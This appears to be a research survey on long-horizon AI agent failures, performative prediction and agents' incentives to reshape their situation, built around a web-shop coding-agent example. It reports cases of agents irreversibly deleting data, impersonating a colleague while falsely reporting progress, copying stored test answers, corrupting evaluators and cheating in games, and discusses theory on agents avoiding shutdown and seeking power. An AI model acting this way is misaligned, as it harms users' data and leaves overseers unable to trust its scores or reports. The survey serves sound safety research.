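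Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts at reasoning problems into the context of 11 models and found that performance dropped by 10–20%. The errors in the new attempts were similar in structure to those in the old ones, and neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. This seems to conflict with the result for thinking models. A likely reason is that a model can do the next addition without considering how it got the earlier ones wrong, whereas a failed attempt at a reasoning problem gives it a line of argument to follow.

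Models also differ in how much earlier mistakes affect them. *Pigeonholing* compared how often models solved each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. For GPT-4.1 the two rates were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.13), so how often it solved a problem from a clean start did little to predict how often it solved it after errors. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

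 The comparison in *Pigeonholing* (2026) used spatial puzzles for these three models, so the figures may not carry over to agent work.

### How often agents recover in real tasks

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest step-by-step evidence. It covers 2,518 runs of agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models, in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of cases.

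For software engineering and computer use, they also had a label of right or wrong for every step.

| | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step | Tasks solved despite a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 72% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 19% |

Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but usually solved the task anyway, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck, because their environment gave them less help. Recovery therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy, much as *u* does in the theory.

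The step labels can make recovery look quicker than it is, because the annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time. A sensible step on top of a corrupted file therefore counts as right. Even in computer use, 42% of steps that follow a wrong step are labeled right. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct.

An agent can also do damage in a run that the benchmark scores as solved. In one such run, the disk filled up and the agent made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space or other resources.

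Some of the rise in errors after a wrong step may reflect hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one causes the next. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and point to evidence that partly answers it. In repeated runs of the same model on the same task, a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls made a departure on the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely. Together with Sinha and colleagues' results from planted histories, this finding makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to task difficulty.

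Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An AI model annotated their sample of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the log held a message or observation that contradicted the mistaken belief while the run was still going, and in 88% of those cases the agents carried on regardless. (The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.)

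The best-known runaway failures come from *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which language models managed a simulated vending-machine business. Every model failed badly in some runs, including the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Typically, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, then went into loops of irrelevant actions or abandoned the business. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context filling up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this pattern a meltdown, in which coherent but wrong behaviour gives way to loops, contradictions and invented tool outputs. Today's models are far more capable than those *Vending-Bench* tested in early 2025, so its results are better evidence of how such failures unfold than of how common they are now.

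One remedy is to return the agent to a point before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several strategies on 82 engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it. Agents that continued from the damaged state stopped improving first. Agents that could restore both their files and their context to an earlier checkpoint solved the most tasks. These agents also kept a short summary of the failed attempt, which matters because, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out, clearing the context removes the diagnosis along with the error. Rewinding can't undo effects outside the agent's workspace, though, such as a sent email or a payment.

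### When a constant error rate misleads

A common shortcut is to assume that each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that any error makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing *N* steps is then *p*^*N*, which falls below one half at 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and at 693 steps when *p* = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to show how a small gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. They state both assumptions, but their own experiments contradict the assumption that steps succeed independently with the same probability.

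The formula underestimates success when agents can recover from errors. It predicts failure after any error, but the software agents above solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a mistake. It overestimates success when a developer measures *p* on short tasks with a clean history, because later steps in longer tasks will follow earlier mistakes.

When an agent's errors cluster, assuming a constant error rate can underestimate both the share of runs with no errors and the number of errors in the other runs. Suppose an agent errs on 3.0% of steps that follow a correct step and 40.4% of steps that follow a wrong one, as in the software runs. In the long run, nearly 5% of its steps are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, about a quarter of 28-step runs would contain no errors. With clustering, 0.97^28, or 43%, contain none.

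Wang and colleagues give a simple model that allows for recovery. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about 64% survive. Halving the rate of new errors without allowing recovery raises survival to only about 31%. These numbers are illustrative. A test that stops at the first mistake would measure only the rate of new errors, not the recovery rate.

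## What happens when the surroundings respond to the deployed system?

The errors in the previous section would occur even if nobody reacted to the agent. But people and software often change their behaviour once a system is in use. In the earlier example, drivers learn to cut in front of an automated car that always leaves a long gap, so the car's designers could measure traffic perfectly before the launch and still get the exposure figure wrong.

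The main theory of such responses is performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are then judged on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized it mathematically. The change can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In both cases, the hospital's new records no longer resemble those it used to train the model.

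### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be a model's settings, which may be one number or billions. The distribution map *D*(θ) gives the data that arises when model θ is in use. *L*(θ, φ) is the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ causes. The performative risk of a model is *L*(θ, θ), its average loss on the data it causes itself.

A model θ is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it causes, so that *L*(θ, θ) ≤ *L*(θ′, θ) for every alternative θ′. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would do better on the data that alternative would cause than θ does on the data θ causes, so that *L*(θ, θ) ≤ *L*(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. When nobody responds to the model, the two definitions coincide.

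An operator can check whether a deployed model is stable by training a new one on current data and seeing whether it performs better. Optimality is much harder to confirm. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that confirming it requires comparing every possible model on the data that each would cause, and an operator usually sees that data only after deploying the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data the model causes never contradicts it.

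### A service that attracts its own demand

Suppose the web shop chooses a service level θ for its customer support, and better service attracts more requests. Demand *z* has a mean of 1 + 0.25θ. The shop gains *z*θ from serving this demand, and the service costs θ²/2, so the shop's loss is −*z*θ + θ²/2.

If the shop treats mean demand as a fixed number *m*, its best choice is θ = *m*. It starts at θ = 0, observes a mean demand of 1 and sets θ to 1. Demand then rises to 1.25, so it sets θ to 1.25, and the next rounds give 1.3125 and 1.328. The sequence settles at 4/3, where the service attracts the same mean demand it was designed for.

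But the shop can do better than the stable level. Substituting 1 + 0.25θ for *z* gives a performative risk of −θ + 0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = 2. The loss there is −1, compared with −0.89 at the stable level. Retraining doesn't lead the shop to θ = 2 because it treats each round's demand as fixed.

The gap of 0.11 is what the shop gains from steering demand. Moving from 1.33 to 2 while demand stayed at 1.33 would raise the loss by 0.22. The extra demand that the better service attracts then lowers it by 0.33. These two changes correspond to the handling and exposure terms earlier in the report, with loss in place of harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning and steering.

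Whether steering benefits the operator depends on the loss. If the shop only wanted θ to match demand and used the squared error (*z* − θ)², retraining would produce exactly the same numbers. The best level would then be 1.33, because the squared error is lowest where the forecast comes true. So the operator can't tell from the retraining history alone whether they would gain by pushing demand up.

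Stability doesn't guarantee good performance either. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecast can match outcomes perfectly, be stable, and still have the highest performative risk of any forecast. For example, suppose that forecasting a 50% chance of an event makes it happen half the time, while any higher forecast makes it certain and any lower one makes it impossible. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right on average, and no other forecast would fit the resulting data better. But its squared error of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast, while a forecast of 100% would have no error.

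### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have their own meanings in this literature:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most it can move per unit of change in the model's settings. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance by which one would have to shift the points of one to get the other.
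- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the settings change (it is not the discount factor used earlier). If the loss curves sharply, a shift in the data moves the best settings only a little.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the settings.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the shop's case, the slope of the loss is θ − *z*, so γ and β are both 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.25, and each round closes three quarters of the remaining gap.

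If the response coefficient is negative instead of 0.25, better service reduces demand, perhaps because customers who get a good answer don't have to write again.

| Response coefficient | Service level over four rounds, starting from 0 | Where retraining settles | Performative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 | 2.5 | None: higher is always better |
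| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nowhere | None: higher is always better |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Nowhere | None: higher is always better |

If each unit of added service attracts more than one unit of added demand, retraining diverges. If it attracts 0.6 units, retraining settles at a service level of 2.5, even though the loss would keep falling without limit at higher levels. Retraining can therefore settle very far from the best outcome as measured by its own loss.

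A penalty on high settings can stop the divergence by making the shop react less to each rise in demand. Adding θ²/2 to the loss doubles its curvature, so the shop sets θ to only half of mean demand. With a coefficient of 1.5, retraining then settles at 2.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who respond by changing three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged when the applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. A version that took one small training step per round also converged when responses were weak, although none of the response strengths tested met its theoretical condition. The credit records were real, but the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants respond.

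### Responses that jump

The condition assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, but many real responses have thresholds. A website may tolerate automated visits up to a limit and then block them. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no single model is stable. Even when the response is gradual, a stable model can be hard to find. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), just past the point where retraining is guaranteed to converge, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution.

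Operators can avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that many standard learning methods, including gradient descent on a convex loss, produce a series of models whose random mixture is close to stable, however the surroundings respond. In the threshold case, an operator could predict 0.50 half the time and 0.49 the other half. Half the outcomes would then be zeros and half ones, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on them than this mixture.

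This result needs a convex loss, where training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼. Because of this constructed worst case, the general guarantee doesn't extend to language models, though retraining one need not go wrong.

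### When a policy changes how the world works

An agent's policy affects its visit distribution through the actions it chooses, even when the world's rules are fixed. If others respond to the policy, the rules change too, so the same action in the same situation may lead somewhere else. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to this case. Deploying a policy π produces an environment with its own rewards and transition probabilities, the chances that each action leads to each next situation. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment it produces. To be optimal, it must earn at least as much as any other policy would after the environment had responded to that other policy.

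In one example, an agent faces a single situation with two actions. The more often it takes action A, the lower the reward for A and the higher the reward for B. For one strength of this effect, the optimal policy is to take A a quarter of the time, which gives a reward of 0.45 for each A and 0.55 for each B, or 0.525 on average. An operator who retrains on that data will see that B has the higher reward and switch to B every time. The environment then responds, and both actions give a reward of 0.5. Because the new data shows no advantage in going back, the new policy is stable even though its reward is lower.

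Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if rewards and transitions change gradually with the policy and the training objective includes a strong enough penalty on concentrated visits. With *S* situations and an agent that looks about *H* steps ahead, the weight λ of the penalty must satisfy

λ > 12 *S*^1.5 (2ε_r + 5*S*ε_p) *H*⁴

where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. For only ten situations, ten steps and sensitivities of 0.01, this gives a weight of about 2 million, while an agent that can earn at most 1 per step earns at most about 10 in total. The penalty would dominate everything else. It would also push the agent to spread its time as evenly as it can over all situations, including hazardous ones it would do better to avoid. (Retraining may well converge with a smaller penalty, since the condition is only sufficient.)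 Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extended the result to problems with very many situations, provided that rewards and transitions have a simple linear structure.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found an efficient method that reaches the optimal policy. It deploys slightly altered policies, measures the reward for each after the environment has responded, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases reward. The proof requires a smooth response and a penalty that outweighs the change in the environment. It also assumes that every policy visits every situation at least some minimum share of the time, so no policy can completely avoid a risky situation, such as being connected to the live database. Because the method learns from real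 responses, a harmful one would occur before the operator could measure it.

Random mixtures help less here than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no alternative policy would earn more reward in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability weights each change of action by how often the current policies reach the situation where it applies, so an alternative that does better only in rarely reached situations counts for little.

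Mandal proved that a learning method can reach local stability however the surroundings respond, but global stability can be impossible. In one counterexample, a chain of situations has two possible ends, one that gives a reward of 1 at every later step and one that gives no reward. Some mixture there is perfectly stable locally, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the transition probabilities can vary only within a range ε_P, the method gets to within about ε_P*H*³ of global stability, ignoring constants, where *H* is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. When *H* is 100, the total reward is at most 100, so this guarantee is informative only if ε_P is below about one in ten thousand.

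An agent can therefore be locally stable even if no one has learned much about the situations it rarely enters, which may be the ones that matter most for a safety rating.

### How well this fits AI agents

The theory fits best when a developer releases a version, users and other software adapt to it, and the developer trains the next version on the new logs. Such adaptation can also produce the web shop's earlier result, in which a safer agent had more incidents. If engineers notice that the agent handles the live database better, they may give it more jobs there, and the added exposure can more than cancel the gain even though the agent did not seek out the database. People who supervise an agent can also adapt, for example by approving more requests as the prompts pile up.

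Such a process can settle at a high level of risk. If the shop trains each version to finish more jobs and doesn't count incidents in the loss, a stable version is one that can't finish more jobs under current conditions, and its exposure may still be high.

The strength of the response depends on how many people a system reaches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments in which consistently moving the top search result down the page changed its traffic by as much as 66%. Combining this with assumptions about where visitors come from, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a price-comparison site. One shop's agent lacks this power over other people's websites. Millions of copies with the same policy might lead many sites to change their rules, but this is an extrapolation from search engines. Mandal and colleagues mention automated cars and recommender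 systems as motivation, but ran their experiments in a grid world with two simulated agents.

The basic theory also assumes that the surroundings react to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. But people remember earlier models, and engineers whose orders an agent once deleted may keep a safer version away from the database for months. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to responses that depend on every earlier model, so this limit applies only to the basic theory.

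The assumption that the surroundings respond gradually is harder to defend for agents. Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can count as performative prediction, with the situations and actions in each run as the data. The earlier example of a connection that stays open is then a case of very high sensitivity, because changing one choice in a thousand shifted about 17% of the agent's time before any person had responded.

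The standard theory's largest omission is an agent that predicts and uses its surroundings' response within a single deployment. In the theory, the surroundings react to a finished model, and the developer learns about the reaction from the next batch of data. But in a single run, the shop's agent could ask an engineer for the database password, read the refusal, and ask again with a more urgent reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning can represent this exchange by treating the engineer's replies as part of the environment, but only if training included similar replies. A language model is also trained on a lot of text about how people react to requests, so it may predict a response that neither it nor any earlier version has caused. *D*(θ) could still record the situations such an agent ends up in, but not whether the agent got there by accident or by planning, or whether its training gave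 it a reason to cause the change in its surroundings.

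## When does an agent gain by changing its own situation?

An agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score, such as a reward in training or a mark on a test. Drift can happen without an incentive, but selection and creation often have one, because an agent that scores better in some situations than in others gains by getting into the ones where it scores better. If the shop's coding agent finishes more jobs with the live database open, training that rewards finished jobs will favour opening it, even if nobody considered the database when writing the reward.

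### A path from the decision to the reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to look for such incentives before the agent is trained. The analyst draws a causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decision, the quantities that make up its reward, and any other relevant variables, with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing only how its decision affects that variable would change its expected reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

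Suppose the shop's agent must decide where to test a repair, and earns 1 if the repair passes the shop's checks and 0 if not. The variable is its situation, meaning whether it has a live database connection open:

where to test → live connection open or closed → repair passes or fails

The path runs through the situation, so a control incentive is possible, but whether there is one depends on the pass rates. Suppose repairs pass 80% of the time with the live connection and 70% without it, because the live data contains oddities that the private copy lacks. The best policy then opens the connection. If the agent did everything else the same but worked in the private copy, its expected reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.7, so it has an incentive to control the connection. If repairs passed 70% of the time either way, there would be no incentive, although the diagram would look the same. If the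 live connection lowered the pass rate to 60%, the agent would have an incentive to keep it closed, so a control incentive can also favour avoiding risk.

Opening the live database may also cause orders to be deleted. If the reward doesn't depend on deleted orders, the deletions don't affect the agent's score, so its incentive to open the database doesn't change.

Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to redesign rewards as well. A recommender system that earns a reward for clicks can gain by changing its users' opinions, since strong emotions may make a person's clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. (The separate model must really capture the original preferences, and not the effect of posts the user has already read.)

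The same method is harder to apply to the shop. The shop could score every repair in a fresh copy that the agent can't touch, but the agent could still learn something from the live data that improves its repair, so the live connection could still affect the score. Copying the live data's oddities into the private copy would remove the gain from using the live connection. Without the password, the agent would no longer be able to choose whether to use that connection.

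The diagrams show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the analyst has to know what causes what to draw them. The theorem covers only a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one. For an agent with hundreds of commands, most situations it can reach probably lie on some path to the reward, so the test will rule out few of them.

### Incentives that a learner does not find

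An agent may never act on an incentive, and the training method has a lot to do with it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. They use three terms for how far an incentive gets:

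- It is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

A news service might score its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. This incentive stays hidden from an algorithm that never sees how its choices affect who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the algorithm may not pursue it, for instance because working out which articles drive readers away is too difficult.

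Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on individual pieces of code. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue the incentive if training reveals it.

In each round of the prediction test, the learner predicts two numbers with no information to go on. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², or zero if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes σ² from the error in the next. When σ² is above 0.25, a learner can therefore lower its total error by deliberately predicting badly. A learner fails the test to the extent that it does this.

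The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating is a failure because it means the learner has given up current reward to improve its next situation.

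### How selection among learners reveals the incentive

Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests, but learners trained with population-based training often failed them. This method trains many learners side by side, compares them at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the game, a learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ once and −½ in every later round, while a steady cooperator earns 0. Selection therefore tends to keep cooperators, even though each learner is trained only on its immediate reward. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons.

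Some failures occurred even when the method compared learners after every step, so comparing them over longer intervals can't fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation also contributed. An agent that cooperates now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. They tried two other methods to separate the explanations. One adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over an interval, and it failed only when the interval was longer than one step.

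The other was Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action. It had no population and gave no weight to the future, yet it failed in 3 of 5 runs, with the agent cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, most of its defections follow a defection and earn −½, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. Cooperation can therefore have the higher average reward, even though defecting always earns more in the current round. Counting the first five runs, 10 of 30 failed. But to get these failures, the researchers had to start the agent in the state that follows cooperation, with a memory of a badly rewarded defection. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

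The retraining that leads to stable models does not take into account what a model could gain by steering its data. Population-based training can include this gain, because it compares learners on data that each has already changed. A company does something similar if it tries several versions of an agent for a month and keeps the one that finished the most jobs. The company may keep a version that arranged easier jobs for itself, even though it did not train any version to do that.

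### Where swapping environments worked

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article always makes them more interested in its topic, and readers who like what they see use the service more. Readers' interests and their use of the service therefore change somewhat under any recommender. The researchers tested whether population-based training would increase these changes.

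At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more shift in the readership and its interests than ordinary training did, but only above 60% accuracy. Below that, it caused less. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and the readership and its interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the audience. In the simulation, the general pattern appeared only when the audience started out evenly mixed and changed faster than its interests did.

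Their remedy is context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its situation then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, possibly its competitor.

Context swapping brought failures in both unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed every run. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with a comparison after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news service, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it made ordinary learners learn more slowly. The copies of the service had drifted apart, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another. Real customers' systems differ at least as much as those copies did, which makes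 the method look unpromising for deployed agents. (Whether short-sighted training can help is a question for later.)

### Language models that raise the score without doing the work

A language model can gain in this way without retraining. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a model with fixed parameters adapts its output over several turns to feedback in its context.

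The survey counts this as a source of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was supposed to measure.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clear case of selection, in which agents analysing contracts worked in folders that still held the results of earlier tests. The agents found the result files, looked up the expected answer to the current case and copied it. They scored 47 out of 47. In a clean environment, with no stored results and no tools, the same set-up scored 68.1%. Across six sets of tests, runs that used the stored answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. These figures show how much an agent can gain from the files, but not how often agents use them, because the 100% scores come only from runs in which they did.

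An agent with more access can create the favourable situation itself. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model write access to the environment that evaluates its code, so that it could corrupt the evaluator and get high scores for wrong solutions. They did this to study how reward hacking develops in training, and don't present such access as typical of real coding systems. They also note that restricting an agent's permissions on the tests is generally simpler than intervening inside the model.

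Agents may need time to discover a way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) followed agents that kept their memory from one text game to the next. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they found a way to cheat, and after cheating once they almost always did it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this set-up. The agents that cheated may have repeated it simply because they now knew a trick that worked. Whatever the reason, an assessor who measured exposure over the first few games would have underestimated it for the rest of the run.

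More training on the reward doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds for language models, each with a reward shown to the model and a hidden safety score. Optimising the reward reliably raised it, but the safety score didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

An agent can also change its situation by changing a person's state of mind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model on simple positive signals from real users. In live comparisons the model received significantly more positive feedback, but its behaviour changed in other ways too, and the paper warns that the method creates openings for gaming the reward. An answer can earn positive feedback through its quality or by affecting the user's mood or opinions, and a rise in positive feedback doesn't reveal which of these caused it. *Large Language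 Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that personalised models might gradually move users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions, but it doesn't measure this effect.

### Agents that ignore a planted solution

An agent can have an incentive and a visible opportunity to act on it, yet not take it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (everyday tasks such as email), it was a command whose help text said it returned the complete solution.

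| Benchmark | Share of all runs that found the solution | Share of all runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A that the researchers had trained further. On Terminal-Bench, agents used the file in 46% to 63% of the runs in which they found it, depending on the model. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

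Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning in runs where the agent found the solution but did not use it. In most of these runs, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing and carried on. The model found only a few cases where the agent preferred its own approach, and none where it avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. Renaming the file made little difference, even when the new name was an instruction to read it first.

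The agents could use the solutions. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, it did so in 95% of runs. Use rose from 37% to 53% when they reminded the model, as it discovered the file, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. Use also rose with more reasoning, from 11% on Terminal-Bench at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool reduced use, perhaps because they went straight to editing without looking around.

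So agents don't always take an available gain, but this is only weakly reassuring. Nothing in these tasks prohibited using the solutions, so the results measure whether agents notice an opening, not whether they would refrain from using it. The increase with reasoning also suggests that stronger models will miss fewer openings. For the shop, a low rate of database use in last year's logs might mean only that last year's model didn't notice the password.

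### Do agents generally seek more options?

Some researchers claim more broadly that agents with almost any goal will tend to move towards situations that leave them more options. If so, a developer could predict part of an agent's exposure without knowing its goals. For example, the developer could expect most agents to seek wide permissions and open connections, and to avoid shutdown.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into mathematics. They define the power of a situation *s* as

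((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the most the agent can earn in total from *s* onwards, and γ is the discount factor. The average E runs over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front stops the figure growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Permanent shutdown then has a power of ½. A situation from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

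Their theorems compare actions by the futures they open up. Suppose one action leads to shutdown and another to a choice between two lasting situations. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and staying running is optimal in the other four. In general, if the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after a second, and the agent has no other way to reach either set, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened the result. In an example from the earlier paper, the original proof guaranteed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements, and the newer result raises this to at least three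 quarters.

These results concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they acknowledge that real tasks rarely meet these conditions and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of drawing them at random. They only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

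Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can learn little about a particular agent by counting rearrangements of its values, because the agent acts on the values it has. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could not easily have had those two values swapped. Likewise, if training reliably gives an agent acceptable goals, it doesn't matter how many unacceptable ones are mathematically possible.

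He also gives a counterexample in which the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because an agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. An assessor who splits one operational situation into twenty can distort an exposure rating in a similar way. The objection undermines predictions based on counting states, but a specific reward can still favour a situation with more options, as in the example of the live database.

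Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim without relying on the reinforcement-learning setting. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility but whose goals are unknown. If one position lets the agent achieve everything that another does, and more in every direction, the agent will prefer the first position under practically any goals. It will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position, so it has a reason to pass through a dangerous situation on the way to a more powerful one.

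But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each. An agent that is content with everything except one outcome is certain to get what it wants in the first position and has a ⅚ chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a ⅓ chance in the first and a ½ chance in the second. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney thinks the general argument predicts more when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, and a coding agent in a web shop is far from that situation.

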